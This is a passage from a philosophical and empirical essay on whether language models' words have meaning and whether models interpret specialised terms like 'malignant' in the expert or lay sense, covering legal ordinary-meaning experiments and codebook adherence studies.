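The argument from tokens is weaker than it looks. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that older systems represented "bank" by one fixed list of numbers, whether the text was about rivers or money. The transformer, the design behind current language models, replaces that list with one that depends on the surrounding words. So a model can be in different internal states for the two kinds of bat when the context distinguishes them. Whether those states are *about* bats is still disputed, but the shared input number doesn't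 settle that question.

Randomness is also a poor reason to deny that a model has intentions, because developers can turn it off and nobody thinks that doing so would give the model intentions. It also doesn't matter much that the network could have processed proteins, since a signal in a nerve cell carries no label to show whether it came from the eye or the ear, and people can still think about what they see. The argument from training is harder to answer, because what a system was trained to do may well limit what its states can be about.

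### Photocopies and Marion Starlight

A language model's words might have meaning even if the model intends nothing. A photocopier intends nothing, yet a photocopied page about Shakespeare is still about Shakespeare, and would be even if the page had blown into a faulty machine by accident. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this *derivative* meaning, which a copy has because of its causal connection to an original that somebody meant. This account is harder to apply to language models because they write sentences nobody has written before, so there is no original sentence to copy.

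Lederman and Mahowald approach the difficulty by considering simpler machines. One machine draws single words at random from human text. Each word it prints is a meaningful copy, but if the words form "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by chance, Lederman and Mahowald judge that the string as a whole means nothing. Another machine takes a human sentence and swaps the names, printing "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is new and false, but it has a meaning because the machine reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence.

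Lederman and Mahowald propose that language models preserve *intelligibility*. Models trained on intelligible text overwhelmingly produce intelligible text, and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on it. Preserving grammar wouldn't be enough, since nonsense can be grammatical, as in "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object by imagining English\*, a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. A model trained on the writings of English\* speakers would plausibly end up with the same internal numbers as one trained on English and print the same strings, so they conclude that models are sensitive only to statistical stand-ins for intelligibility, not to intelligibility itself. But a photocopier would also print the same page for either community, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies normally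 have meaning. The example seems to show only that identical machines can print text with different meanings, which externalists have expected since the Twin Earth thought experiment.

Another weakness of derivative meaning is that copying alone doesn't determine whether a model's word has the expert sense or the ordinary one. A photocopy of the word "malignant" takes its sense from the one page that was copied, whereas a model's "malignant" derives from all the mixed usage in its training text. The surrounding text might determine which of those sources give the word its sense. In a document that reads like a pathology report, for example, the word plausibly derives from pathology reports. A model's word would then have the expert sense in some documents and the ordinary sense in others, and a one-line answer to a one-line request may provide too little context to decide.

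Lederman and Mahowald themselves doubt that copying alone explains what a model's words refer to. They asked ChatGPT, then running OpenAI's GPT-4, to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts using the new name. ChatGPT described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, and it is very unlikely that any earlier text had used it for him, so the name almost certainly didn't inherit that reference from the training data.

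Perhaps the name gets its reference from other people's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider the people who gave feedback during training, the model's creators, the user who wrote the prompt, and the reader. They find the reader the most promising, but a reader can make just as much sense of words formed in sand by the wind, and those words mean nothing.

A simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to *interpretationism*, a theory in the philosophy of mind, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should therefore take such cases as evidence that models have intentions. If the theory is true, a model can probably have the thin intention that Mandelkern and Linzen left open. People who think intending requires consciousness,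 or some particular inner structure, have no reason to treat these cases as evidence of intentions.

Grindrod takes a middle position that suits the division of linguistic labour rather well. He applies the philosopher Gareth Evans's theory of names, which distinguishes a name's *producers*, who have dealings with its bearer and keep the name attached to it, from its *consumers*, who merely pick it up. Grindrod argues that a model can use words meaningfully as a consumer, because it relies on a language that already exists, but that it cannot be a producer. Being a consumer would make a model's relation to "elm" much like Putnam's. Marion Starlight is awkward for the claim that a model cannot be a producer.

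### Does it matter what the system is for?

One answer to the argument from training is an externalist position, mentioned by Mandelkern and Linzen, on which chatbots' words can refer but those of bare language models cannot. The reasoning dates from the time of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. It holds that a state inside a system represents something only if its function is to carry information about that thing, and that this function depends on what the whole system is for.

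GPT-3's function was to continue text, which required information about words, not about skin or rashes. It could often answer a question such as which king of England came immediately before John, but it could do so by tracking which sentences are common, and such a system would probably repeat common misconceptions too. A medical chatbot has to work out what is wrong with somebody, and its advice will tend to be bad if it is wrong about whether the user has a red patch on their calf. So it can have states that represent rashes as well as the word "rash".

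Once a chatbot has such states, it can share people's concepts in the same ways that people share them with one another. It might link its own concept of shingles to the public word "shingles" and treat the two as having to stand for the same thing. It might use what people tell it as a kind of instrument, so that one of its internal symbols tracks headaches even though it has never had one. Or it might defer to experts, which on this account requires only that it be disposed to change how it uses a word to match their usage. For example, if a chatbot calls a mark from a felt-tip pen a tattoo, but stops applying the word to such marks after a user corrects it, it has some claim to possess the concept of a tattoo.

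The tattoo example is of limited help with expert meanings because the correction comes from an ordinary user. A chatbot that accepted anyone's correction would be deferring to its users. If a user insisted that a benign but deadly tumour was "malignant", the word would take on its ordinary sense for as long as the correction lasted. To defer to experts, a system has to respond differently to different people's corrections.

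Developers also blur the line between the two kinds of system when they train a text predictor to follow instructions. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state refers to something only if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long and indirect chain, and evolution, learning or training selected it for carrying that information. Lederman and Mahowald report that in the 2023 version of this work, the selection happens mainly when people rate a model's answers, since the raters hold it to a standard of truth. They object that models not trained on such ratings also produce text that seems meaningful. But if the account is right, it matters who the raters were, because those who rewarded correct pathology would tie "malignant" to something different from those who rewarded whatever sounded right to them.

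*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, replaces etiological functions with "deployment functions". An etiological function is one that a thing has because of its causal history, such as its training. A system gets its deployment function from what people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it only to predict tokens. Its internal parts have whatever functions contribute to that end, and nobody needs to know what those functions are. Similarly, the minerals that made Roman concrete resist seawater had a function, although the Romans knew nothing about them.

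On this account, a model might represent malignancy in the pathologists' sense while a laboratory uses the model to sort biopsy reports, and stop doing so when a novelist uses it to write dialogue, even though nothing inside the model has changed. Externalists can accept that. But the account is about internal states, and we would need a further argument to extend it to the meaning of printed words.

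### Lucie's credit score

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, go further than any of these in dropping conditions modelled on human speakers. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550, which leads her bank to refuse her a mortgage. Lucie asks what makes the number 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a network with ten layers and about 150,000 connections, but this doesn't help her understand. Cappelen and Dever think the answer lies in the program's history and surroundings rather than in the network, just as examining a banknote's molecules wouldn't explain why it is worth anything.

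Kripke's account doesn't fit SmartCredit as it stands, because nobody pointed out high-risk borrowers to the program and named them, and it has no intention to use words as others do. Cappelen and Dever regard these requirements as peculiarities of how humans refer. They look for a more abstract pattern that people and machines could share, and they find a counterpart to naming in training. Programmers label old cases "high risk" or "low risk", a scoring function penalises the program for departing from those labels, and the training process adjusts the network to reduce the penalty. This *anchors* the program's output to the property of being high risk.

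They admit that the details are harder. Suppose a programmer, Pat, labels thousands of defaulters "high risk" but mistakenly gives the same label to three people, A, B and C, who repaid their loans. Is SmartCredit anchored to being high risk, or to being high risk *or one of A, B and C*? The second answer looks right if anchoring depends on what the labelled cases have in common, while the first looks right if it depends on what Pat meant the label to indicate.

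The choice of scoring function may matter as well. Suppose SmartCredit gives a truly high-risk borrower a 0.001 probability of being high risk instead of 0.01. The penalty rises by less than 2% under the Brier score, which squares the error, but by 50% under log loss, which uses a logarithm (from 2 to 3, in base 10). Programs trained on the two scores will make different mistakes, so they may be tracking slightly different groups of borrowers. Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing the interpretation that would give people the most knowledge from the program's output.

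Of all these theories, this one gives experts the most direct way to determine what a machine's output means, because they can do it by labelling the cases. But much then depends on what the labels record. Cappelen and Dever first describe SmartCredit as learning from scores that human credit assessors had assigned, and later discuss labels based on who defaulted. The choice of labels arguably determines whether the program's term "creditworthy" is tied to what assessors count as a bad risk or to a failure to repay.

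Extending the idea from SmartCredit to a general language model is also hard, since nobody has labelled every use of "malignant" in the training text. For names, Cappelen and Dever propose that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that millions of men are called Muhammad, so if a famous boxer is the dominant source, a model that tells some other Muhammad his credit score will be referring to the boxer. Context-dependent representations may weaken this objection. For words like "malignant", though, a rule that favours the dominant source favours whichever group supplied most of the information, and that group may not be the pathologists.

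### Is "malignant" like "Peano"?

Most of the argument so far has been about names and words for natural substances. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion for that narrow class but object to extending it. The histories of "democracy", "love" and "mathematics" don't lead back to an object that anyone could have pointed at. "Here" and "us" depend on where the speaker is and whom she has in mind, and a language model has no obvious location.

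They also object, more radically, that words don't refer to anything. As internalists, they think people do the referring, by means of what is in their minds. Luke's message and the ants' trail have the same shapes. On the internalist view, the difference lies in the reader, who suspects that Luke meant something.

The objection about scope is a fair criticism of the examples Mandelkern and Linzen chose, and "creditworthy" is certainly more like "democracy" than like "Peano". But Burge's arthritis argument requires only that the community's practice set a standard for using the word, not that a chain of use lead back to an object. "Creditworthy" may well have such a standard, so an externalist who wants to cover specialised terms should rely on Burge more than on Kripke.

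Baggio and Murphy raise a difficulty for their own, more radical objection. If "Peano" in a machine-written biography doesn't refer to Peano, nobody can call the biography's sentences about him true or false. They think the public has to be able to do this, and they would like "electron" in a machine's summary of physics papers to count as referring to electrons. They suggest that the characters a model plays, rather than the model itself, might count as members of the community. That would let the public check machine text, but it is close to what Mandelkern and Linzen wanted.

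### The instruction and the answer

Whichever side is right, the meaning of the hospital's instruction is unaffected. A person wrote "list the patients with malignant tumours", and her words get their meaning from her and her community, in whatever way human words do. The model can therefore satisfy or violate the instruction even if its own words have never referred to anything. Suppose it carries out the task by moving patients' files into a folder. If the writer used "malignant" in the expert sense, leaving out the file of the woman with the small skin cancer violates the instruction, just as it would if a clerk or a simple keyword search had selected the files.

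This separation is harder to maintain when a model drafted the instruction. If a manager reads the draft and sends it out, she adopts its words as her own, as people do with a form letter. If one model passes an instruction to another and nobody reads it, the meaning of the wording depends on how the reference debate is resolved, unless the second model can use what a person originally asked for instead.

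The debate also affects how readers should treat a model's reports. If "malignant" in the note about Mrs Hall gets its meaning from the community, the note is true or false as it stands, and a pathologist can contradict it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that readers supply a meaning, which they call *ersatz meaning*, by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the note. On their view, readers should choose the interpretation they can expect to learn the most from. But the note isn't testimony, because nobody has asserted anything, so trusting it can't be like taking a colleague's word.

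A reader could instead treat the note as evidence, like the reading on a thermometer. She would then want to know how often the model prints "malignant" for tumours that pathologists class as malignant. Cappelen and Dever consider a similar proposal for a program that detects stop signs in photographs, and they doubt that it avoids the hard questions. Changes too small for a person to notice can reverse such a program's classification, so success on past photographs doesn't show that it was responding to stop signs. Similarly, a model that did well on routine tumour records might have been responding to something that usually accompanies malignancy, such as an alarmed tone in the doctor's notes.

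Someone at the hospital might ask the model which sense it is using, and it might answer that it follows the pathologists. For Mandelkern and Linzen, that answer could be a true statement, while for Hattiangadi and Schoubye it is another string that needs interpreting. On either view, the person can test the answer by giving the model cases on which the two senses differ, such as the benign tumour pressing on the man's brainstem, and seeing how it classifies them.

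## Do models use specialised terms as experts do, or as most text does?

A model trained to predict text has to learn which contexts go with which usage of a term, because it has to continue each writer's text as that writer would. It can't simply average everyone's usage, even though most people who write about tumours are not pathologists. After "the biopsy showed", the word "malignant" nearly always has the pathologists' sense, however many novelists have written about malignant stares.

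### A mixture of senses

A toy calculation shows how much the surroundings can matter. Suppose that one in five uses of "malignant" in the training text has the expert sense, so that its probability is 0.2 before anyone looks at the context. Now suppose the instruction mentions biopsy reports, and that such a mention is ten times likelier when the writer has the expert sense in mind than when she has the ordinary one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the expert sense becomes

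(0.2 × 10) / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) = 2 / 2.8 ≈ 0.71

The minority sense is now more probable. If the cue is only four times as likely under the expert sense, the probability of that sense is 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5, so the two senses are equally probable.

Developers can also change the starting probability by training a model further on specialist text or on sample answers that specialists have approved. The table compares starting probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5.

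| Cue in the instruction | Expert sense starts at 0.2 | Expert sense starts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Four times likelier under the expert sense | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Ten times likelier under the expert sense | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Giving the expert sense a higher starting probability helps with pathology reports but is a drawback when a request contains no medical cue. In such requests, the ordinary sense used to be four times as likely as the expert one and is now no more likely.

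These figures are invented, and a model may not do anything like this calculation when it processes an instruction. Real cues also overlap: "biopsy" and "histology" often appear together, so the second adds less information than the first, and multiplying their ratios would overstate the evidence.

A more basic problem is that the calculation estimates what people who write like this usually mean, which may not be what this author wants. A hospital manager who hurriedly writes "can you pull the malignant ones" gives little sign that she is using the term as pathologists do, yet she may be dismayed to get anything other than the cases they classify as malignant.

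### Does medical training help?

If further training on medical text gives the expert sense more weight, a medically trained model should be better at medical terms, though it might also find them where there are none. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared two small models on two tasks that used terms from anonymised hospital notes. The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta, and UltraMedical, a version of Llama that other researchers had trained further on medical material.

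In the first task, the model read a term in the note where it appeared and had to pick the right definition from five. The wrong options described closely related things, such as other major blood vessels for "aorta". The general model scored 76.1% and the medical one 74.1%, compared with 20% for guessing. The margins of error overlap, so this is best treated as a tie.

The second task was to identify whether a term was jargon in its context, meaning that a layperson would be unlikely to understand it. The general model scored 58.8% and the medical one 53.1%, both not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

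The two models made opposite mistakes on the second task. Of the 368 terms that only UltraMedical got wrong, 367 were terms it labelled as jargon but the answer key counted as everyday language, such as "elevated", "consumption" or "vaccination". Of the 197 terms that only the general model got wrong, 196 were jargon it missed, such as "dressings" on a surgical wound or "compression" as a treatment for vein disease.

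This is roughly the pattern that a higher starting probability would produce, but the task doesn't directly test which sense a model gives a word, because models have to guess what laypeople understand. A model could interpret "elevated" correctly and still misjudge how many people know it. Keng and Sun suggest that the general model took "dressings" in the culinary sense, but a model that understood the medical sense could also have answered that the word wasn't jargon, since many laypeople know that wounds have dressings.

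The answer key is also open to question. Keng and Sun started with terms that experts had marked as hard for readers with no more than a seventh-grade education, then reclassified a term as everyday language if software found its medical definition similar enough to a non-medical dictionary definition. So when UltraMedical labelled these reclassified terms as jargon, its labels matched the experts' original judgement.

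Keng and Sun also treated each answer as a sum of contributions from 1,056 internal components and measured how often each component, taken alone, favoured the right answer. The two models relied on much the same components. The best four on the definition task were the same in both, and removing the top twenty reduced either model's accuracy to chance. Medical training seems mainly to have amplified components that were already there, although the method measures only their direct effects on the answer and could miss a deeper reorganisation.

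To test this, Keng and Sun adjusted how much each component counted. The adjustment reduced the weight of two components that pushed UltraMedical towards the answer "jargon" almost to zero, and the model's score on the second task rose from 53.1% to 56.1%. The same procedure slightly lowered the general model's score. Both components were also among the most useful for picking definitions, so what helps a model find a technical meaning may also make it too likely to treat a word as technical. Nine components in the general model did well on jargon from both medicine and materials science, but not on ordinary reading questions. They may carry a general signal that a word is a specialist term, whatever the field.

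Two models with eight billion parameters each provide little evidence about much larger ones, and UltraMedical's extra training may have differed from the general model's in more than its subject. The study is therefore weak evidence that medical training generally makes models worse, though it is a good reason not to assume that a model sold as medical will be better with medical terms.

### Patients' words and doctors' words

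Researchers can also look for a gap between lay and expert usage by describing the same facts in both vocabularies. Aguiar, Zweigenbaum and Naderi (2025), in *Am I eligible?*, did this for clinical trials, which publish criteria for including and excluding patients. Aguiar rewrote 50 patient descriptions by hand, replacing medical language with words a patient might use. For example, "ear discharge" became "fluid in my ear", and "dyslipidemia" became "cholesterol". Four open-source models then judged whether each patient was eligible for particular trials, whose criteria stayed in technical language.

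The models' F1 scores ranged from 64.7 to 73.1 with medical wording and from 56.5 to 71.8 with patients' wording, though the best model's score fell only slightly. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.

Some of that loss may come from information removed in the rewriting rather than from how models interpret words. One rewriting replaced "ALS" with "sclerosis", a word in the names of several diseases, so even a neurologist would have been less sure what the patient had. The result is therefore encouraging about the better models, which can mostly match a patient's phrase to the corresponding technical criterion.

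"Fluid in my ear" has no rival technical sense, so Aguiar and colleagues tested translation between two vocabularies. The tumour instruction requires models to choose between two senses of one word, so the study doesn't settle how they would interpret "malignant". A harder test would include a patient who calls his benign tumour "malignant" because his surgeon has told him it could kill him.

### Asking a chatbot what "landscaping" means

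If lay usage dominated what models learn, models should at least be good guides to a word's ordinary meaning. Some American lawyers and judges hope they are. US courts often read a contract or statute as an ordinary English speaker would, though they have separate rules for deciding when a technical meaning applies.

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), the dispute was about whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked chatbots "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?" In a concurring opinion, which is separate from the court's ruling, he suggested that such answers could help judges. He reasoned that models learn from an enormous range of text, from "Ph.D. dissertations to gossip rags and comment threads", and so could predict how ordinary people use words.

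Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, Newsom asked chatbots the same kind of question about "physically restrained", a phrase in the federal sentencing guidelines. The issue was whether the phrase covers threatening somebody with a gun without touching them. This time he gave chatbots a more modest role, as an aid alongside dictionaries.

Newsom bases a recommendation on the idea that models learn the statistics of lay usage. But his list of sources includes dissertations, which may well use a word in a technical sense. A huge mixture of text is good evidence of ordinary meaning only if something separates the ordinary uses from the specialised ones, and a question about one word, asked without context, provides few cues for separating them.

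Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, argue that judges should not put such questions to chatbots at all. They describe four beliefs behind the practice as myths:

- that training text reflects natural language use
- that developers optimise chatbots to make correct statements about ordinary language
- that chatbots can accurately summarise their own training data
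- that chatbots are less biased than the tools judges already use

The third belief matters most here. A model might use "landscaping" as gardeners do and still be unable to report how they use it, much as fluent speakers often can't explain the grammar of their own sentences. When a chatbot answers Newsom's question, it may be imitating what people write about words in dictionaries and online forums, so a judge may get a paraphrased dictionary entry when he thinks he is getting evidence of how millions of people use the word.

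Waldon and colleagues also showed that very small changes to a question, which a judge might make without noticing, could reverse a chatbot's answer. They would still let judges use chatbots to look for arguments they had overlooked, as long as the judges assess each argument themselves.

### Vehicles, burst pipes and a bath full of paint

Researchers can check whether models follow ordinary usage by asking people and models the same questions. Their results look contradictory at first.

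Several of the optimistic results concern the word "vehicle". In 2020 the legal scholar Kevin Tobia, who also ran the water experiments, published a survey of more than 2,800 English speakers about which objects, such as buses, bicycles and skateboards, count as vehicles. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams, whose work Waldon and colleagues cite among the proposals to consult models, put the same questions to GPT. Some ways of asking failed, and the most successful was to ask about beliefs and have GPT answer on a rating scale. Engel and McAdams then used that wording to study how GPT answers when told that "vehicle" appears in a particular legal rule, or that the rule has a particular purpose.

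Kruse (2026), in *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, went further and simulated the whole survey. He had OpenAI's GPT-4o play 2,835 participants with realistic demographic backgrounds and found no statistically significant difference between their answers and the real ones (p = 0.915). If both sets of answers came from the same distribution, a gap at least as large as the observed one would turn up about nine times in ten. This result doesn't show that there is no difference.

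Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, got much worse results. They used 138 short stories about insurance claims, based on real policies, from an earlier study that had shown them to more than 1,300 Americans. For each story, the reader has to say whether the loss is covered, which depends on the meaning of a phrase in the policy. They asked 15 models about every story, wording the question in nine ways that differed in form but not in content. The wordings included "yes or no?", "no or yes?", and questions about whether the model agreed or disagreed that the policyholder was covered.

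The verdict stayed the same across all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and story. Three models each gave the same answer to every story when asked the plain yes-or-no question, which suggests that they weren't responding to the stories.

That headline figure makes the models look a little worse than they were, because some of the wordings are hard for people too, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is *not* covered. A model may misread a double negative but still interpret "landscaping" consistently. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, gave the same verdict on at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 stories. But difficult wording doesn't explain all the inconsistency, since verdicts were unanimous only a third of the time even without the four wordings that caused the most trouble.

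The researchers described agreement with people as "moderate at best". GPT-4's answers to the plain question accounted for 60% of the variation between stories in how many people said "covered". With the most favourable cut-off, its answers would predict the majority view in 83% of stories, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

In one case that GPT-4 misjudged, a sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her insurance policy covers a sudden flow of water from "an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people thought she was covered.

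These studies differ in so many ways that they don't really conflict. "Vehicle" is a common noun, and GPT-4o may have seen the published survey about it in training, a concern Kruse discusses. The insurance stories combine an unfamiliar clause with an unfamiliar accident. Engel and McAdams searched for a wording that worked and checked it against the survey, whereas Purushothama and colleagues varied the wording to see what would go wrong. Kruse simulated a crowd and compared distributions, while Purushothama and colleagues compared verdicts story by story. Many of the 15 models Purushothama and colleagues tested were also small or had no training beyond text prediction, because the team wanted to test the assumption in Newsom's argument that exposure to vast amounts of text is enough by itself, which seems to be wrong.

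In newer models, the instability may be fading while the mismatch with people persists. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues in which OpenAI's GPT-5, when allowed to reason before answering, gave fairly steady answers across wordings, but these still didn't correlate well with people's. In *Speaking of Language*, Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026) conclude that the best commercial models are less sensitive to phrasing than small ones but sometimes give an implausible yes or no. A stable model that misjudges ordinary usage is arguably more dangerous in court than an unstable one, because asking again won't expose the error.

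Purushothama and colleagues also report a study by the legal scholar Eric Martínez, who used real American cases about ordinary meaning and found that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of the questions. Martínez found this encouraging because the model tracked lay opinion at least as well as the courts did. Purushothama and colleagues think judges should hesitate to trust a model that is wrong a fifth of the time. If the only alternative is a judge's intuition, Martínez's comparison with the courts is the better one. But a lawyer can't keep rephrasing a question to a judge until she gets the answer her client needs, as she can with a chatbot.

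A more radical criticism is that none of these scores measures the right thing. James Grimmelmann and two co-authors argue that models don't always give consistent answers (the reliability gap) and that a consistent answer doesn't necessarily measure what a legal text means (the epistemic gap). They claim experiments can't close the epistemic gap because "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning".

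Arbel and Hoffman (2026), who had earlier proposed that courts use models to interpret contracts, reply in *Generative Gap Filling* with a test whose correct answers are known. They took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked people and models to pick the original from four options. Laypeople were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time, and models 88% of the time. The models were almost perfect on terms that were normal for that kind of deal. Their accuracy fell to about 60% when the parties had agreed on something unusual, which was still better than every group of people.

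This impressive result only partly answers the objection. Recovering a missing clause is a different task from deciding whether a trampoline is landscaping, and courts disagree about the second kind of question because nobody wrote the answer down. The experiment does support the idea that context selects among possibilities. It also suggests that a model is likely to misinterpret a specialised word when the writer means something that writers of such documents seldom mean.

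### Which ordinary people?

A model that matches lay opinion on average might still represent some laypeople better than others. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) studied "reasonable", a legal word whose application is often supposed to reflect what ordinary people think. They asked 26 models and 500 people for 25 quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat to make repairs. About half the people gave a reasonable figure and the rest an ideal one, while the models gave only reasonable figures.

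The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers but varied less. They also leaned towards governments and companies, and were closer to the answers of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated. The researchers call these findings initial. If they hold up, a chatbot asked for the ordinary sense of a term will tend to give one narrow version of it. That would be a real loss, because Piantadosi, Kidd and their colleagues estimated that even common nouns have many variants.

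Laypeople and lawyers disagree about some legal concepts. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) compared models with people on negligence, consent and contracts, and found the models closer to lay intuitions than to legal doctrine. For example, both people and models treated a lie about the essence of what someone is agreeing to as undermining consent more than a lie about some other important matter. The models usually matched the direction of such effects in people's judgments, but often made them larger or smaller.

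This is the best evidence here for the suspicion that models give specialised words their lay sense. But the comparison was with studies of laypeople, and a question written like a legal brief might have drawn an answer closer to a lawyer's, as the mixture calculation would predict.

### Defining, applying and updating

Saying that a model "knows" what an expert term means can mean that it can state the experts' definition, that it can apply the term to cases as they do, or that it would change how it applies the term if they changed their usage. A medical student may be able to define a term without being able to apply it as experts do, and a retired doctor may be able to do both but keep applying the term the old way after experts change their usage.

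To answer Newsom's question, the chatbots only had to give a definition. Keng and Sun's first task tests a similar ability for medical terms, but choosing among five definitions is easier than producing one, and both of their models were small.

Researchers have studied application much more, and in newer models. The insurance stories and the "reasonable" quantities test how models apply the ordinary sense. *Am I eligible?* tests the expert sense only indirectly, because a model could misjudge a patient through bad arithmetic about ages or doses as easily as by misunderstanding a word.

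*When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* tested this more directly, by having models classify legal clauses. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, got the best F1 score, 0.60, ahead of GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which do. More reasoning made the results worse. The study attributes the decline to models interpreting ambiguous legal terms too broadly, not to a lack of legal understanding. If that is right, a model's ability to define a legal term correctly is poor evidence that it will apply the term correctly. Stronger models are now available, and they may no longer have this problem.

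None of these experiments tests the third ability, which would distinguish a model that defers to experts from one that merely agrees with them, as the case of the two people who both apply "arthritis" only to inflamed joints showed. Retraining a model on newer text wouldn't test it either. If pathologists redrew the boundary of "malignant" next year, a model trained the year after would pick up some of the new usage, but it would pick up new slang in the same way. The new usage might also be a small minority of its training text at first, because decades of reports follow the old boundary.

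A proper test would tell a model that pathologists had changed their criterion for "malignant" without learning anything new about tumours, then ask it to sort the same records again without telling it to adopt the change. The comparison would be the same announcement from a group with no relevant expertise, such as hospital caterers. A model that re-sorted the records in both cases would just be following whatever it had read most recently. Re-sorting them only for the pathologists would be much more like semantic deference.

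## Does a model follow an expert definition when the instruction supplies one?

A user who worries about how a model will interpret "malignant" can include the pathologists' criterion in her request, so the model doesn't have to infer whose usage she means. This helps only if the model applies the definition. A model that learned the word from a huge mixture of text may still use it in the familiar sense.

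Most of the research on this question comes from social scientists, who turn news reports and political texts into data with a *codebook*, a written set of category definitions and rules for annotators. Many now give the codebook to a language model instead of to research assistants. Codebooks directly test whether a model follows a supplied definition, because they often define familiar terms in unfamiliar ways. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) gives the example of "protest". One widely used scheme for coding political events counts labour strikes as protests, while the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, excludes them. A model that uses the definition it is given should therefore label strikes differently under each.

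Researchers usually report a model's accuracy, meaning how often it agrees with labels that people assigned. This differs from adherence, which is whether the model's labels follow from the definition it received. Suppose a hospital gives a model the pathologists' definition of "malignant" and 100 tumour records, and the expert and ordinary senses of the word give the same answer for 90 of them. A model that ignores the definition and labels only the deadly tumours malignant is 90% accurate, but it misclassifies all ten tumours for which the definition makes a difference.

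### Putting the wrong name on a definition

Halterman and Keith devised seven tests of adherence and ran them on four small open models, using a codebook for sorting reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve kinds. The easier tests check whether a model can locate information in the codebook, for instance by quoting a definition word for word and asking for its label. Three of the models did well on these tests.

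The harder tests check whether the definitions affect the labels. One adds a rule to the codebook that a category doesn't apply if the document discusses elephants, and a remark about elephants to the document. A model that follows the codebook should withdraw the label only when both additions are present. Another test replaces every label with a meaningless name such as LABEL_1, so the model has only the definitions to go on. A third keeps the real names but attaches each one to a different definition. If the definition of a riot is listed under "assassination", the correct label for a street battle between two crowds is "assassination".

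Halterman and Keith gave these harder tests to two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both did poorly on the elephant test and did worse with meaningless or swapped names than with the original ones. Halterman and Keith conclude that the models were relying on the names' ordinary meanings.

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The codebook has fifteen categories for what one political actor does to another. With the full codebook, the average F1 score was 0.52 when the categories had meaningless names and 0.08 when their names were swapped. The definitions worked tolerably well with meaningless names, but the familiar names may not explain the whole drop, because the instructions, the sample answers and some definitions still used the original names. A model that kept labelling protests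 as protests may have been following those remaining parts of the original codebook.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, counted answers that matched the moved definition separately from those that matched the original pairing of names and definitions, because a low score on a swap test also doesn't show what the model did instead. They used ten rearrangements and 1,000 documents from each of three datasets. On American protest reports, Mistral-7B matched the moved definition 10.75% of the time and the original pairing 55.80% of the time. Picking one of the eight labels at random would have matched the moved definition 12.5% of the time.

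A smaller run, with 200 documents per dataset and one rearrangement, included a model ten times the size.

| Dataset | Mistral-7B: moved definition | Mistral-7B: original pairing | Llama-3.3-70B: moved definition | Llama-3.3-70B: original pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 16.5% | 56.0% | 24.5% | 57.0% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 6.0% | 15.5% | 24.5% | 45.0% |
| Party manifestos | 3.0% | 28.5% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

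The larger model followed the moved definitions more often on two datasets and never on the third, where it had 49 labels to choose from. On all three, its answers still matched the original pairing of labels and definitions at least about twice as often as the moved one.

These results are less damning than they look, because a swapped codebook is a very odd instruction. A research assistant who found the description of a riot under the heading "assassination" would probably suspect a clerical error and put the headings back, which is fairly sensible but would score zero on the test. An expert definition usually draws a new boundary for a category. Mishra and colleagues describe their rearrangements as a diagnostic and note that moving whole definitions between names doesn't test whether a model can learn such a boundary.

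Worked examples can get models to apply moved definitions that they otherwise tend not to follow. When Mishra and colleagues added labelled examples that followed the original pairing, Mistral-7B's average F1 against the moved definitions was between 0.02 and 0.03 on the three datasets. When they relabelled the same examples to match the moved definitions, it rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. The examples may have made it clear that the rearrangement was deliberate, or the model may also have been copying labels from similar texts. In a related experiment with the ordinary codebooks, on two of the datasets, a simple program that gave each text the most common label among its nearest examples achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that examples brought.

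### Fuller codebooks and further training

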